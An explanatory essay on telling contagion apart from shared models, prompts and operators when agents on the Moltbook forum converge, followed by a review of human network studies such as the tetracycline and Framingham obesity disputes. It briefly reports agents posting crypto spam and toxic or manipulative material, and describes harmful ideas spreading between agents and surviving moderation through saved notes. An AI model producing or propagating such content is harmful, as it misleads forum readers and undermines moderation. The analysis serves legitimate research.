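# Separating contagion from common cause when populations of AI agents converge

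## How separate agents come to say the same thing

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions without a person typing each instruction. An agent forum is a website where only such programs may post and comment. On Moltbook, the best-known agent forum, many agents write alike. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected the site's first three and a half days of posts and comments and found that about 9.4% of messages contained the phrase "my human", an agent's term for the person who runs it.

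A motif is a recognisable phrase, theme, symbol or practice that a researcher can count in posts. Convergence means that agents' outputs grow more alike over time, whatever the cause. Agents can converge by copying one another, as people on forums do. But two agents that have never read each other's writing can also produce the same sentence, because the same model writes for both, both start from the same instruction file, or one person runs both. The posts look identical in either case.

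### What a Moltbook agent runs on

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit: agents post in topical communities called submolts, such as m/general and m/philosophy, comment under posts and vote them up or down, while humans watch. Holtz's data contain one post from the day before the opening, 44 from the day itself, about 400 from 29 January and about 7,400 from 30 January, when the site became widely known. On 10 March Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, whose team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

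De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments from 184,909 active agents in 33,324 submolts between 27 January and 6 October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than a factor of ten, while posting settled at roughly 10,000 a day.

It is less clear how many people run the agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced 1.5 million registered accounts to about 17,000 human operators, an average of 88 each. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the X accounts that owners had linked to their agents' profiles, and found that 99.99% of the 106,916 accounts were linked to only one agent. Both figures may be right, because Wiz counted registrations, most of which never led to a post,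 and one person can hold several X accounts. But neither figure shows how often one person posts through many agents.

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs continuously on the operator's own machine and sends text to an outside company's language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. OpenClaw also puts several plain text files into the model's context, the text a model receives before it writes anything. According to OpenClaw's documentation, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, boundaries and tone, AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions, USER.md holds a profile of the operator, and HEARTBEAT.md holds the instructions for its regular check-ins. An agent reads SOUL.md at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the Bau Lab, a research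 group that runs several agents. Operators can edit these files, but agents whose operators leave a default file unchanged all receive the same text from it.

Moltbook also supplies its agents with text. An operator joins by installing a "skill", a file named SKILL.md with instructions to wake and visit Moltbook at a fixed interval, called a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server for reading the feed and deciding whether to comment or post. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues' reconstruction, Moltbook shortened the interval from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February. Whoever edits the checklist can therefore reach every participating agent within half an hour.

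The feed is the layer that carries other agents' writing. Votes can decide its order, and every new agent joins the same five submolts by default, so large numbers of agents see the same few posts. The last layer is the human operator, who writes the persona and can also dictate posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate the operators' influence from the agents' own behavior.

Little of this carries over from one session to the next unless the agent writes it down. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* contains the sentences "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity", and sets up daily notes. People can remember a catchy phrase without writing it down, but a phrase that an agent reads in the feed is gone from its context at the next session unless it went into those notes or turns up in the feed again.

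### Five explanations of a shared motif

Contagion, or influence, means that an agent produces a motif because it read another agent's output and would not have done so otherwise. The clearest candidate on Moltbook is a reply that restates the post above it. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a classifier over pairs of posts and comments and labelled 1.26% of the pairs as rephrasings, a share that rose as reply chains grew deeper. The classifier found no argumentative connection in 64.55% of pairs. Replies therefore seem to spread few ideas, though a comment can pick up a phrase from a post without engaging its argument. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) found slower influence when it tracked how far agents' expression of gender moved towards that of the accounts they followed. The estimates were close to zero or insignificant early on, but positive and modest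 between weeks 33 and 48.

The simplest alternative to contagion is a shared model, since agents built on the same model inherit the habits of tone and vocabulary it learned in training. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes during their 40 days of data. Some behavior shifted overnight when a file changed. The flattering tone, the uniform vocabulary across communities and the near-identical self-descriptions did not, and they attributed these to the model. That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because OpenClaw's own files could also shape what agents post, and edits to Moltbook's files don't change them. It is hard to know how many agents share a model, because only 1.5% name one in their profile. Of those, 89% name Claude.

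Shared prompts and platform instructions can also lead agents to say the same thing. Of the 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues gathered, 63.4% went to a single submolt, m/general, the only community named in the posting examples in the 41 archived files. Agents that copy the example will post to m/general even if none of them follows another. But the default explains only part of the crowding. Automated messages that "mint" cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of the posts in m/general, and without them its share of the site drops to about 23%.

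Wording can have the same origin. Holtz counted the word "memory" 13,065 times in those first days, about 102 times per thousand messages. Every agent with an unedited AGENTS.md starts its session by reading a passage about waking up fresh and keeping notes. That file would have been enough to explain the word's frequency, though this does not prove it was the source.

An outside event or a common operator can also act on many agents at once. Of the 4,532 submolts in Holtz's data, agents created 4,464 on 30 January, the day of the publicity. The evidence for common operators is cruder and consists of repeated messages, including 2,050 copies of one promoting a Trump-themed memecoin, 715 of a variant, and 1,521 of a pitch that opened "yo fren ai wanna make a few buck". Seven such templates made up 16.1% of all messages. Holtz found few near-duplicates among the remaining messages, so the templates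 were repeated word for word or not at all. Language models that read a message and respond to it tend to vary the wording, so a script is the more likely source, although Holtz does not rule out that malfunctioning models produced some of the repetition.

Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to become linked, so that they resemble each other without any influence. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 submolts, which are communities of AI agents, over 18 weeks. It scored the similarity between texts on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning. A newcomer's first post scored 0.47 against the typical content of the submolt it had chosen and 0.34 against that of a random other one. First posts were closer to the chosen submolt in 41 of the 42. Agents who stayed for ten weeks or more did not grow more alike, even in submolts that were converging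 overall. The paper concludes that the submolts became distinctive by attracting agents who already fitted and losing those who did not.

Rapid adaptation could also produce the pattern that Li and colleagues attribute to selection, a problem that bears on every study of agents. An agent writes its first post after picking the submolt and, quite possibly, after reading a page of it. A person may take months to absorb a community's way of talking, but a language model can do it within one context window, before it has posted anything. An agent that adapted completely on its first visit would score high on arrival and show no drift afterwards. Li and colleagues also had no access to the agents' persona files, which would most likely contain the reason an agent chose a community.

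### Contagion as a difference between two probabilities

These explanations can all be true of the same motif, so it helps to define contagion as a quantity. Take one agent and one motif, and compare two situations that are the same in every respect except that in one of them the agent read a post containing the motif:

contagion = P(motif, if exposed) − P(motif, if not exposed), all else equal.

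An agent is exposed to a motif only if the motif was in the text it read, not just somewhere on the site. If the agent would use the motif with probability 0.05 after reading it and 0.04 otherwise, contagion contributes one percentage point, however often the motif appears. This definition of contagion is counterfactual because on each heartbeat an agent either reads the post or does not, and nobody observes the other case.

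Under contagion, one agent's post enters the feed, and a second agent reads it and repeats its motif. If the post were hidden and all else stayed equal, the motif would disappear from what the second agent writes. Under common cause, a shared model, instruction file or operator leads each agent to the motif separately, and neither agent influences the other. Hiding the first agent's post would then not change what the second agent writes.

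Homophily is harder to distinguish from contagion. Suppose an operator gives an agent a persona obsessed with cryptocurrency. The persona leads the agent to m/crypto, where it reads a certain slogan, but the persona also makes it likely to write that slogan anyway. A complete log would show the agent reading the slogan before writing it, even though the reading had no effect. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that records of who is linked to whom cannot, in general, separate homophily from contagion.

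Replies raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) tracked emotional tone along reply links on Moltbook, and describes these links in its limitations section as showing "conversational association, not causal intent".

Researchers who have an agent's files and model can run it twice from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. They can run it once with the post in its feed and once without, and repeat the pair a few hundred times to average out the randomness in the model's wording. On a live forum, though, the files are on thousands of private machines, and outsiders see only the posts.

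### How much agreement needs no reading at all

The second term of the formula, the probability without exposure, is the motif's base rate, and its effect adds up faster than intuition suggests. An invented example shows this. Say that each post an agent writes has a 4% chance of containing some motif, perhaps a remark about forgetting everything between sessions, and that 1,000 agents write ten posts each without ever reading one another. The chance that an agent avoids the motif in all ten posts is 0.96 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.665. The chance that it uses the motif at least once is

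1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.335,

so about 335 of the 1,000 agents will have used it. An observer who kept a running tally would see 40 users after the first round of posts, 78 after the second, 185 after the fifth and 335 after the tenth. That looks like adoption.

If contagion had a small effect, and reading the forum raised the chance from 4% to 5% for every post, the tally after ten rounds would be about 401 users. Contagion would account for only 66 of them, roughly one in six.

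Growth in the number of posts strengthens the illusion. Moltbook went from 44 posts on 28 January to about 400 on the 29th and 7,400 on the 30th. A motif with a constant 4% base rate would have appeared in about 2 posts, then 16, then 296. A chart of those counts would show explosive growth caused only by the arrival of more agents.

An average rate can also hide differences between agents. If 100 of the 1,000 agents have a persona that produces the motif in 40% of their posts, and the other 900 never produce it, the average is still 4%. But after ten posts, about 99 agents have used the motif instead of 335, all of them with that persona. If those 99 have gathered in one submolt, the motif will look like a local outbreak.

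Accounting for base rates can also reveal clustering that raw percentages obscure. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified posts and comments by how harmful they were and found that only 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts, while 61.0% of safe comments were under safe posts. They took this as a sign that the hostility came from the commenters and had little to do with the post. But only 3.1% of the material was toxic, while 39.2% was safe. If toxic posts draw about as many comments as others, toxic comments appeared under toxic posts nearly ten times as often as expected by chance, while safe comments appeared under safe posts only about one and a half times as often. So hostility does cluster in threads, but these percentages can't show whether one hostile post provoked the next or the threads attracted agents who write that way anyway.

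### Why the explanation matters

The remedy depends on the cause. If a harmful motif spreads through reading, the forum can remove posts, rank them lower or limit who sees them. If the motif comes from the model, changing the feed will not help, and the operators need a different model or different prompts. If it comes from the platform's own instructions, editing them should work, and there is some evidence from Moltbook that such edits do. When the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. When a redesigned checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues had no comparison group for either change, and the second drop began from an unusually high level, but the size and timing of the first drop make coincidence unlikely.

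Other edits did much less. An instruction against cryptocurrency promotion in m/general cut the number of such posts by 83%, but their share fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because posting fell across the site. After further rule changes on 25 February, the share was 53.1%. One would expect this if scripts wrote most of those posts, since scripts don't need to read the instructions. Blocking accounts is more promising against a motif that a few operators push, since ten of 30,528 authors produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative and malicious material that Zerhoudi and colleagues identified. Where sorting causes the convergence, Li and colleagues suggest influencing which agents join a community and which stay.

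Contagion and a shared source also pose different dangers. A motif that comes only from a shared source can become only so common, because each agent keeps producing it at its base rate and no agent raises another's. With contagion, the danger depends on how many further agents each carrier infects. If 100 agents carry a harmful idea and each passes it to 1.2 others on average (the figures are again invented), the next two rounds bring 120 and then 144 new carriers, and the number keeps growing even after someone deletes the post that started it. At 0.8, the rounds bring 80 and then 64, and the idea dies out after reaching about 500 agents in all.

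If a thousand agents each read and copy one popular post, that is contagion by the definition above, but the spread may stop there. To sustain itself, it needs a second hop, in which an agent that picked up the motif passes it to another that never saw the original source. The daily notes that OpenClaw agents keep could help an idea survive between hops, because a phrase saved there returns in the agent's next session even if moderators have removed it from the site.

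A shared model carries a different risk, and in one respect a worse one, because its habits appear at the same time on every site where agents use it, and isolating the agents from each other does not help.

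## Tetracycline and obesity: why records of friends cannot settle the matter

Sociologists and epidemiologists were trying to separate contagion from common cause among people long before agent forums existed. They usually rely on records of who is friends with whom and when each person took up a habit. Two long disputes, one over an antibiotic and one over obesity, show why such records leave the question open.

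### Doctors and tetracycline

In the mid-1950s, researchers from Columbia University studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle had begun selling in November 1953. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medical practice with and up to three they went to for advice. The team also searched prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug.

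The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel gave the full account of the tetracycline study in their book *Medical Innovation* (1966). Doctors whom colleagues named more often adopted the drug substantially earlier, as Granovetter (1973) noted in *The Strength of Weak Ties*. Doctors who advised each other or discussed cases tended to start prescribing it at about the same time. Coleman and colleagues argued that a new drug leaves doctors unsure what to do, and that people who are unsure "turn to each other for cues".

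For decades the study was a standard example of social contagion. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, reanalysed the data and concluded that contagion was not the main cause of adoption. The contagion he did find seemed to pass between doctors who held similar positions in the network, and so competed for standing, rather than between doctors who talked to each other.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, looked instead at the marketing that had reached all the doctors at once. In the drug's first year, Lederle budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States, about two a week. It also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent sales representatives to doctors' offices. Of the doctors who had adopted tetracycline, 57% said a sales representative had first influenced them, and 7% said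 a colleague had. But 28% named colleagues as their final source of information, against 5% for sales representatives.

The original study provided little information about advertising, although it began as an advertising study. Pfizer wanted to know whether to keep promoting a drug in the *Journal*, where it ran its own newsletter instead of ordinary advertisements. The questionnaire therefore asked about newsletters but not other advertising.

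Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start in a given month. Their first model included the doctor's characteristics, the season and the share of the doctor's contacts who had already adopted. Its results suggested contagion, since doctors with the most exposure had two to three times the odds of adopting as doctors with none. When they added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, giving older pages less weight, Lederle's advertising had a clear effect and the contagion effect became statistically insignificant under all four measures of exposure.

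This result does not rule out influence among the doctors. The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month and rose along with adoption, so some of the effect of colleagues could have been attributed to advertising. The correlation between Lederle's advertising and the measures of exposure to colleagues was 0.68 to 0.80. Van den Bulte and Lilien also concede that a moderate effect of colleagues on the final decision could have disappeared in a model that did not separate hearing about a drug from judging it. A reanalysis by Peter Marsden and Joel Podolny is harder to dismiss, because it in effect compared doctors only with others in the same month, when all of them faced the same national campaign. In that comparison, doctors whose contacts had adopted were not significantly more likely to adopt.

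Doctors can still influence each other's prescribing, but the tetracycline records can't show it. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011), which Van den Bulte co-wrote, found contagion in the adoption of a later drug after controlling for marketing. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber on people who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, in response to the rain and not to each other.

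The shape of an adoption curve doesn't help either. If a product's price falls steadily and the most that people will pay for it follows a bell curve, adoption will start slowly, rise steeply and then level off, even if no one influences anyone else. Diffusion researchers often read this S-shaped curve as a sign of contagion.

### Obesity among friends

*The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007) used records from the Framingham Heart Study, which had enrolled people in a Massachusetts town from 1948 and later their children. Each participant had named relatives and a close friend so that staff could trace them. Christakis and Fowler used these handwritten records to build a network of 12,067 people, observed between 1971 and 2003, and analysed 5,124 of them as the people others might influence.

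Their model predicted whether a person was obese at one examination from the person's age, sex, education and obesity at the previous examination, and from a friend's obesity at both. A person's chance of becoming obese was 57% higher if a friend became obese in the same interval. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 6% to 123%, probably in part because only 45% of the 5,124 people had a friend in the network. The increase was 40% for siblings and 37% for spouses, with no increase for immediate neighbors.

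Christakis and Fowler knew that homophily and shared surroundings could produce the same pattern. They adjusted for the friend's earlier weight to account for homophily. They argued against shared surroundings by pointing out that the association was as strong for friends who lived far away as for friends who lived close by. They also used the direction of the friendship, reasoning that a new fast-food restaurant should affect both friends equally, whoever had named whom. The increase in risk was 171% if two people had named each other and 57% if only the person at risk had named the friend. If only the friend had done the naming, there was no significant association.

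The economists Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher disagreed. In *Is Obesity Contagious?*, they repeated the analysis on another dataset, and the friend effect became indistinguishable from zero once they used standard econometric techniques. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (2008), they applied a similar method to traits that friends should not be able to pass on, using data on between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents. Having a friend with acne was associated with 1.62 times the odds of having acne, and having a friend with headaches with 1.47 times the odds of having headaches. Each extra inch of a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of an inch in the person's own height. When they controlled for the adolescents' surroundings, all three associations shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

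*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) gives an example that shows what such controls are for. Two students, Cam and Sam, move to the same neighborhood, where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight at once. Sam takes the bus to a distant grocery store for some months, then gives up and gains weight too. In the records, weight gain seems to pass from Cam to Sam. Ogburn calls this environmental confounding, because people who share a tie also share surroundings that change them both. As a remedy, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher proposed comparing people only with others in the same community, which works if the researcher knows each community's boundaries.

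Christakis and Fowler replied in *Social Contagion Theory* that the acne and headache results were not significant at the usual 5% level, and that the effects were much smaller than those for obesity. They also argued that these traits might spread between friends. The adolescents reported the traits themselves, and a friend can teach someone to treat acne or make it normal to complain of headaches. Height could depend on shared habits of eating, exercise and smoking.

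The point about significance is fair for acne and headaches, whose confidence intervals are consistent with no effect. It does not hold for height, where the estimate is 0.18 and the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.26. Shared habits would make friends' heights correlate just as much if the friends had chosen each other for those habits or picked them up at the same school. A better defence is the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's calculation of how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away each result. The obesity and smoking results were reasonably robust, those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so, and weak factors could account for the results for acne, headaches and height.

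The dispute has not ended. In *Here’s a useful response by Christakis to criticisms of the contagion-of-obesity claims* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalled describing the original paper as "many times debunked" and complaining that people still cite it without mentioning the criticisms.

### How a hidden trait imitates influence

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher objected that one method gave implausible answers. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) argued in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that the problem is in the data, so no method can separate contagion from homophily without further assumptions.

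"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" starts from a parent's question: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him. Or the two may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind it would lead both of them to jump.

Suppose that nobody has measured this taste, that it makes friendship between similar people more likely, and that it affects each person's behavior every year. Then Joey's behavior last year predicts Ian's behavior this year, in three steps:

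1. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey likes thrills.
2. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's taste is evidence of Ian's.
3. Ian's taste makes him more likely to jump.

In the town as a whole, Joey's taste does not predict Ian's. But friendship depends on both tastes, so a researcher who looks only at friends selects pairs whose tastes tend to match. Statisticians call the friendship a collider because both tastes influence it. Selecting cases by a collider creates a correlation between causes that were otherwise unrelated.

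An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half the people in a town are thrill-seekers, who jump in any given year with probability 0.6, while the others jump with probability 0.1, and nobody influences anybody. If 90% of friendships join people of the same type, a person whose friend jumped last year has about a 49% chance of jumping this year, and a person whose friend did not has about a 27% chance. If people were paired at random instead, the chance would be 35% whether or not the other person jumped last year.

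Accounting for Ian's own past, as Christakis and Fowler did, does not solve the problem. In the same invented town, people who did not jump last year have about a 41% chance of jumping this year if their friend jumped last year and a 20% chance if the friend did not. The friend's behavior still seems to double the chance of jumping, because one year without a jump is only weak evidence that a person dislikes thrills.

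Ogburn gives a similar example about weight. Pat and Lee become friends because recent injuries have ended their running. Pat gains weight first, and Lee does some months later. Their weights in September would not have shown the injuries that were about to make them both gain weight.

Shalizi and Thomas show that the problem remains even if the researcher adds other observed traits, lets friendships change over time, brings in a third person, or assumes that all relationships between variables are linear. Changing friendships can also add a bias of their own. In *The “unfriending” problem*, Nyhan (2011) simulated people who were more likely to keep friends who resembled them, and found that the statistical model Christakis and Fowler used overstated influence. Christakis and Fowler replied that friendships in Framingham changed too little for this to matter much.

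The researcher can separate contagion from common cause by measuring either everything in the hidden trait that affects behavior or everything in it that affects who becomes friends with whom.

### Why the direction of a friendship does not help

Christakis and Fowler's argument from direction assumes that whatever friends have in common, they have in common equally. Ogburn extends the story of Pat and Lee to show why this is wrong. Pat names Lee as a friend because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee belongs to a support group full of injured runners and names Lou, who has the same injury as Lee. Lee is the person most like Pat, but Lou is more like Lee than Pat is. The strength of an association can therefore depend on who named whom, even if neither friend influences the other.

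Shalizi and Thomas tested this in a simulation of 400 people, each with a hidden trait between 0 and 1. People with similar traits were more likely to know each other, and each person named one acquaintance as a friend, favoring those near the middle of the scale. The trait drove each person's outcome upwards over time, and no one affected anyone else. They simulated the network 5,000 times and fitted a regression each time. In about 77% of the simulations, the named friend's apparent effect on the person who named them was larger than the apparent effect in the opposite direction. If direction made no difference, that would happen about half the time. The regressions also reproduced the ordering that Christakis and Fowler found, with the largest effect for mutual friends.

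This can happen only if the people whom others name differ systematically in the hidden trait from the people who name them, and the trait relates to the outcome differently in different parts of its range. Christakis and Fowler doubt that real networks meet both conditions to any great extent. They also cite simulations by Theodore Iwashyna and colleagues in which people chose friends by an unobserved characteristic and their regression method still detected influence accurately. Those simulations show that the method can succeed in some populations, but records of friends and outcomes do not show whether Framingham is one of them. The direction in which friends are named is therefore some evidence of influence, but it is weak in Framingham because the confidence interval for mutual friends (59% to 326%) overlaps with the one for friends whom only the person at risk had named.

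The first condition probably holds on an agent forum. If votes decide the order of the feed, many agents read a few popular authors who don't read them back, and those authors probably differ from other agents in their models or personas.

### The reflection problem

Influence can also come from a whole group. The economist Charles Manski asked in 1993 whether data can show how far people's behavior depends on the average behavior of their group, and found that in general they cannot. He called this the reflection problem, after the difficulty of working out from simultaneous movements whether a person moves the image in a mirror or the image moves the person. Suppose that an agent's use of some motif, y, depends on its own persona, x, on the average use in its submolt, ȳ, and on the average persona there, x̄:

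y = b·ȳ + c·x + d·x̄

Here b is the influence of what the others write, and d stands for anything else that goes with being among agents of that kind, such as a shared operator. Averaging both sides over the submolt gives ȳ = (c + d)·x̄ / (1 − b), so the group's average behavior is just a multiple of its average persona. Putting this back into the equation leaves

y = c·x + [(b·c + d) / (1 − b)]·x̄

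We can work out c and the value of the whole bracket from the data, but not b and d separately. If c and the bracket both equal 1, then b could be 0.5 and d could be 0, which means strong influence, or b could be 0 and d could be 1, which means no influence. More posts of the same kind would not help, because both pairs of values predict exactly the same posts. Shalizi and Thomas took up Manski's problem and considered whether knowing who is linked to whom, and not just who belongs to which group, would supply the missing information.

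### What such records can still support

Shalizi and Thomas offer three partial remedies. The first is to limit how large an association homophily alone could produce, so that a larger one would be evidence of influence. They leave finding such limits to future work, and show that a regression coefficient can't supply one by itself. In a simple linear model, the apparent influence due to homophily is the product of three quantities: how strongly the trait relates to the friend's earlier behavior, how similar friends are in the trait, and how strongly the trait affects present behavior. Values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 would give an apparent influence of about 0.25, and other values could give almost any figure. VanderWeele takes a more practical approach and calculates how strong the hidden factor would need to be to explain the association.

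Another remedy avoids selecting on friendship. The researcher splits the population in half at random, tests whether one half's past behavior predicts the other half's present behavior, and averages the result over many such splits. Influence would make the one predict the other, but homophily alone would not. Shalizi and Thomas admit that the test may have very little power, because most people in one half have no connection to most people in the other. It also fails if one person's hidden trait affects another person other than through observable behavior.

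Another proposal is to find clusters of closely connected people and compare people only within the same cluster, assuming that people in a cluster have similar traits. This usually reduces the confounding but doesn't remove it, and wrongly drawn clusters can make it worse.

A comparison by Felix Elwert and Christakis seems more useful for forums. It adds a third person who is just as similar to the first but should have no influence on them. In their study of widowhood, this was a man's ex-wife. The association between her death and his shows how much homophily produces, and any additional association for his current wife is probably influence. For an agent, the equivalent would be a second agent with the same model and persona file whose posts the first never read.

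### The same hidden causes on an agent forum

On a forum, an agent's model, persona file and operator correspond to Ian's taste for thrills, because each can affect both what the agent writes and which agents it reads. The platform's instruction files and outside events correspond to Lederle's campaign and Cam's fast-food restaurants, because they reach many agents at once.

Outsiders can record some of these shared influences. Archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files give the dates of many edits, so a researcher can compare agents on the same day, just as Marsden and Podolny in effect compared doctors in the same month. News events have dates too. But few agents name their model, and outsiders can seldom see an agent's persona file or identify its operator.

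A large sample also contains less evidence when its agents share operators. Ogburn gives the effective sample size as n / (1 + b/σ²), where n is the number of individuals, σ² is the variance of the outcome, and b (unrelated to the b above) is an individual's average total covariance with all the others. Suppose that 1,000 agents belong to operators with 50 agents each, and that the outcomes of agents with the same operator have a correlation of 0.2. Then b/σ² is 49 × 0.2 = 9.8, and the 1,000 agents provide about as much evidence as 93 independent ones. A researcher who treats them as 1,000 independent agents will report far too much certainty.

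Researchers who run their own agents, or whose volunteers share their logs, can record influences on behavior that Christakis and Fowler could not. Apart from random choices of wording, what a language model writes depends only on the model, its settings and the text in its context. A full log of all three therefore meets the first of Shalizi and Thomas's conditions, that the researcher record everything in the hidden trait that affects behavior. It also captures the operator's influence, as long as the operator acts through typed instructions and does not post by script. The log has to identify the exact version of the model, since the company that hosts it can change it.

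The agent's daily notes need more care, because they can be part of how a phrase spread. Comparing only agents with identical notes will remove that part of the spread from the estimate along with the common causes. The comparison should hold constant the notes as they stood before the agent read the post.

Even complete records can't separate contagion from common cause unless similar agents read different things. If every agent with a cryptocurrency persona reads the same slogan, the researcher has no agents with that persona who didn't read it to use as a comparison. Forums may produce such differences by chance, for example when two agents with identical files wake at different times and find different posts at the top of the feed. Otherwise the researcher has to create them by randomly choosing which agents see a post, as several experiments on people have done.

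## Photo tags, a mobile app, shared links and songs: tests of influence on people

The tetracycline and Framingham researchers studied at most about 12,000 people and had only rough dates. Online services record the exact time of each action by millions of users, and their owners can also change what users see. Between 2006 and 2012, four studies used these advantages to look for influence, each in a different way.

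### Shuffling the dates of photo tags

Users of the photo-sharing site Flickr label their pictures with tags and list other users as contacts. In *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian (2008) asked whether people pick up tags from their contacts. They used 16 months of data on about 340,000 users who had tagged at least one photo, and analyzed 1,700 tags separately, including colors, objects and events such as "halloween".

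They began by measuring how strongly each tag clustered among contacts. Take a user who has not yet used a tag but has a contacts who have. The probability p that this user starts using it in the next time step is modelled as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α · ln(a + 1) + β

β sets the base rate and α measures the clustering. If α is 0, a user's odds of starting don't depend on how many contacts use the tag. If α is 1, the odds are proportional to a + 1, so one contact who uses the tag doubles them and three contacts quadruple them, compared with having none. On Flickr, α was above 1 for almost every tag.

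Contagion would produce such clustering, but so would friends living in the same city and photographing the same landmark. The shuffle test uses dates to tell these apart. If friends only share tastes or surroundings, those similarities may determine who uses a tag, but the order in which they start should be random. The researcher therefore keeps the network and the set of people who used the tag, randomly shuffles their starting dates, and recalculates α. If people had been copying their contacts, α should drop, because after the shuffle many of them start before the person they copied.

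In an example network of six users, Ben lists Ana as a contact and sees her photos, Cleo sees Ben's, Dan sees Cleo's, Eve sees Dan's and Finn sees Eve's. All six end up using the tag "lighthouse". The table gives the day each user first used it in three invented cases.

| Case | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the one before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
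| All live near a lighthouse | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Two clubs visit it three weeks apart | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 22 | 20 |

Six people are too few to estimate α, but we can count how many of the five links have a viewer who started after the person they view. When each user copies the one before, all five do. The six dates can be arranged in 720 ways, with an average count of 2.5, and only one arrangement gives five, so the test points to influence. When all six merely live near a lighthouse, the count is two. Half of the 720 arrangements give two or fewer, so the test can't distinguish the real dates from shuffled ones.

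Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also used an edge-reversal test, which applies Christakis and Fowler's argument from direction to the whole network. It reverses every link but keeps the dates, so that Ana now views Ben's photos. In the copying case the count falls from five to zero, and in the second case it rises from two to three. A large change counts as evidence of influence.

On Flickr, shuffling the dates or reversing the links left α almost the same for nearly every tag. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues concluded that influence could not account for the clustering, either because people seldom browsed their contacts' photos or because they did not take up the tags they saw there. They did find a hint of copying in misspelled tags. Reversing the links made essentially no difference for "graffiti", a slight difference for "grafitti" and a larger one for the still rarer "graffitti". People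 seldom arrive at the same rare misspelling independently, so copying is easier to detect. But the differences were small, and Shalizi and Thomas found a weakness in the argument behind the edge-reversal test.

The third case in the table shows how the shuffle test can go wrong when nobody copies anybody. Ana, Ben and Cleo belong to a photography club that visits the lighthouse at the start of the month, and the other three belong to one that goes three weeks later. Four of the five links join people who started within two days of each other. Shuffled dates give two such links on average, and only one shuffle in ten gives four. With a few dozen clubs instead of two, a result like this would look like overwhelming evidence of influence. The proof that the test can rule out influence assumes that each person's date is drawn independently from the same distribution, and an event that reaches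 groups of friends at different times violates that assumption. The paper's simulations made the same assumption, so they could not have revealed the problem.

This weakness produces false alarms, so it does not undermine the negative result for Flickr tags. Other behavior on the site may still have spread by influence. *Individual Behavior and Social Influence in Online Social Systems* (2011) attributed the adoption of geotagging, which attaches a location to a photo, largely to social influence. People may well learn about a new feature from a friend, whereas they can think of a tag like "halloween" on their own.

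Posting times on an agent forum are public, so anyone could shuffle them. The network is harder to determine. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues could treat a contact list as a rough record of who saw whose photos, but a Moltbook agent reads a ranked feed full of posts from accounts it does not follow. The test therefore needs a log of which posts each agent had in its context and when.

### Matching app users with similar people

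Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, studied Yahoo! Go, a mobile service for personalized news and other content that Yahoo launched in July 2007. They had each user's adoption date, up to the end of October, and the daily message traffic among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. They also had 46 characteristics of each user and their network, such as age, country, phone type, and how many pages of sport, weather or finance the user looked at each day.

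Among the contacts of people who adopted the service, the share of adopters was five times that among non-adopters' contacts. Friends were also between 100% and 500% more likely to adopt within two days of each other than they would be with shuffled dates. Under the shuffle test, this would count as influence. But friends may also be similarly keen to try new technology, in which case they would adopt at about the same time without any influence.

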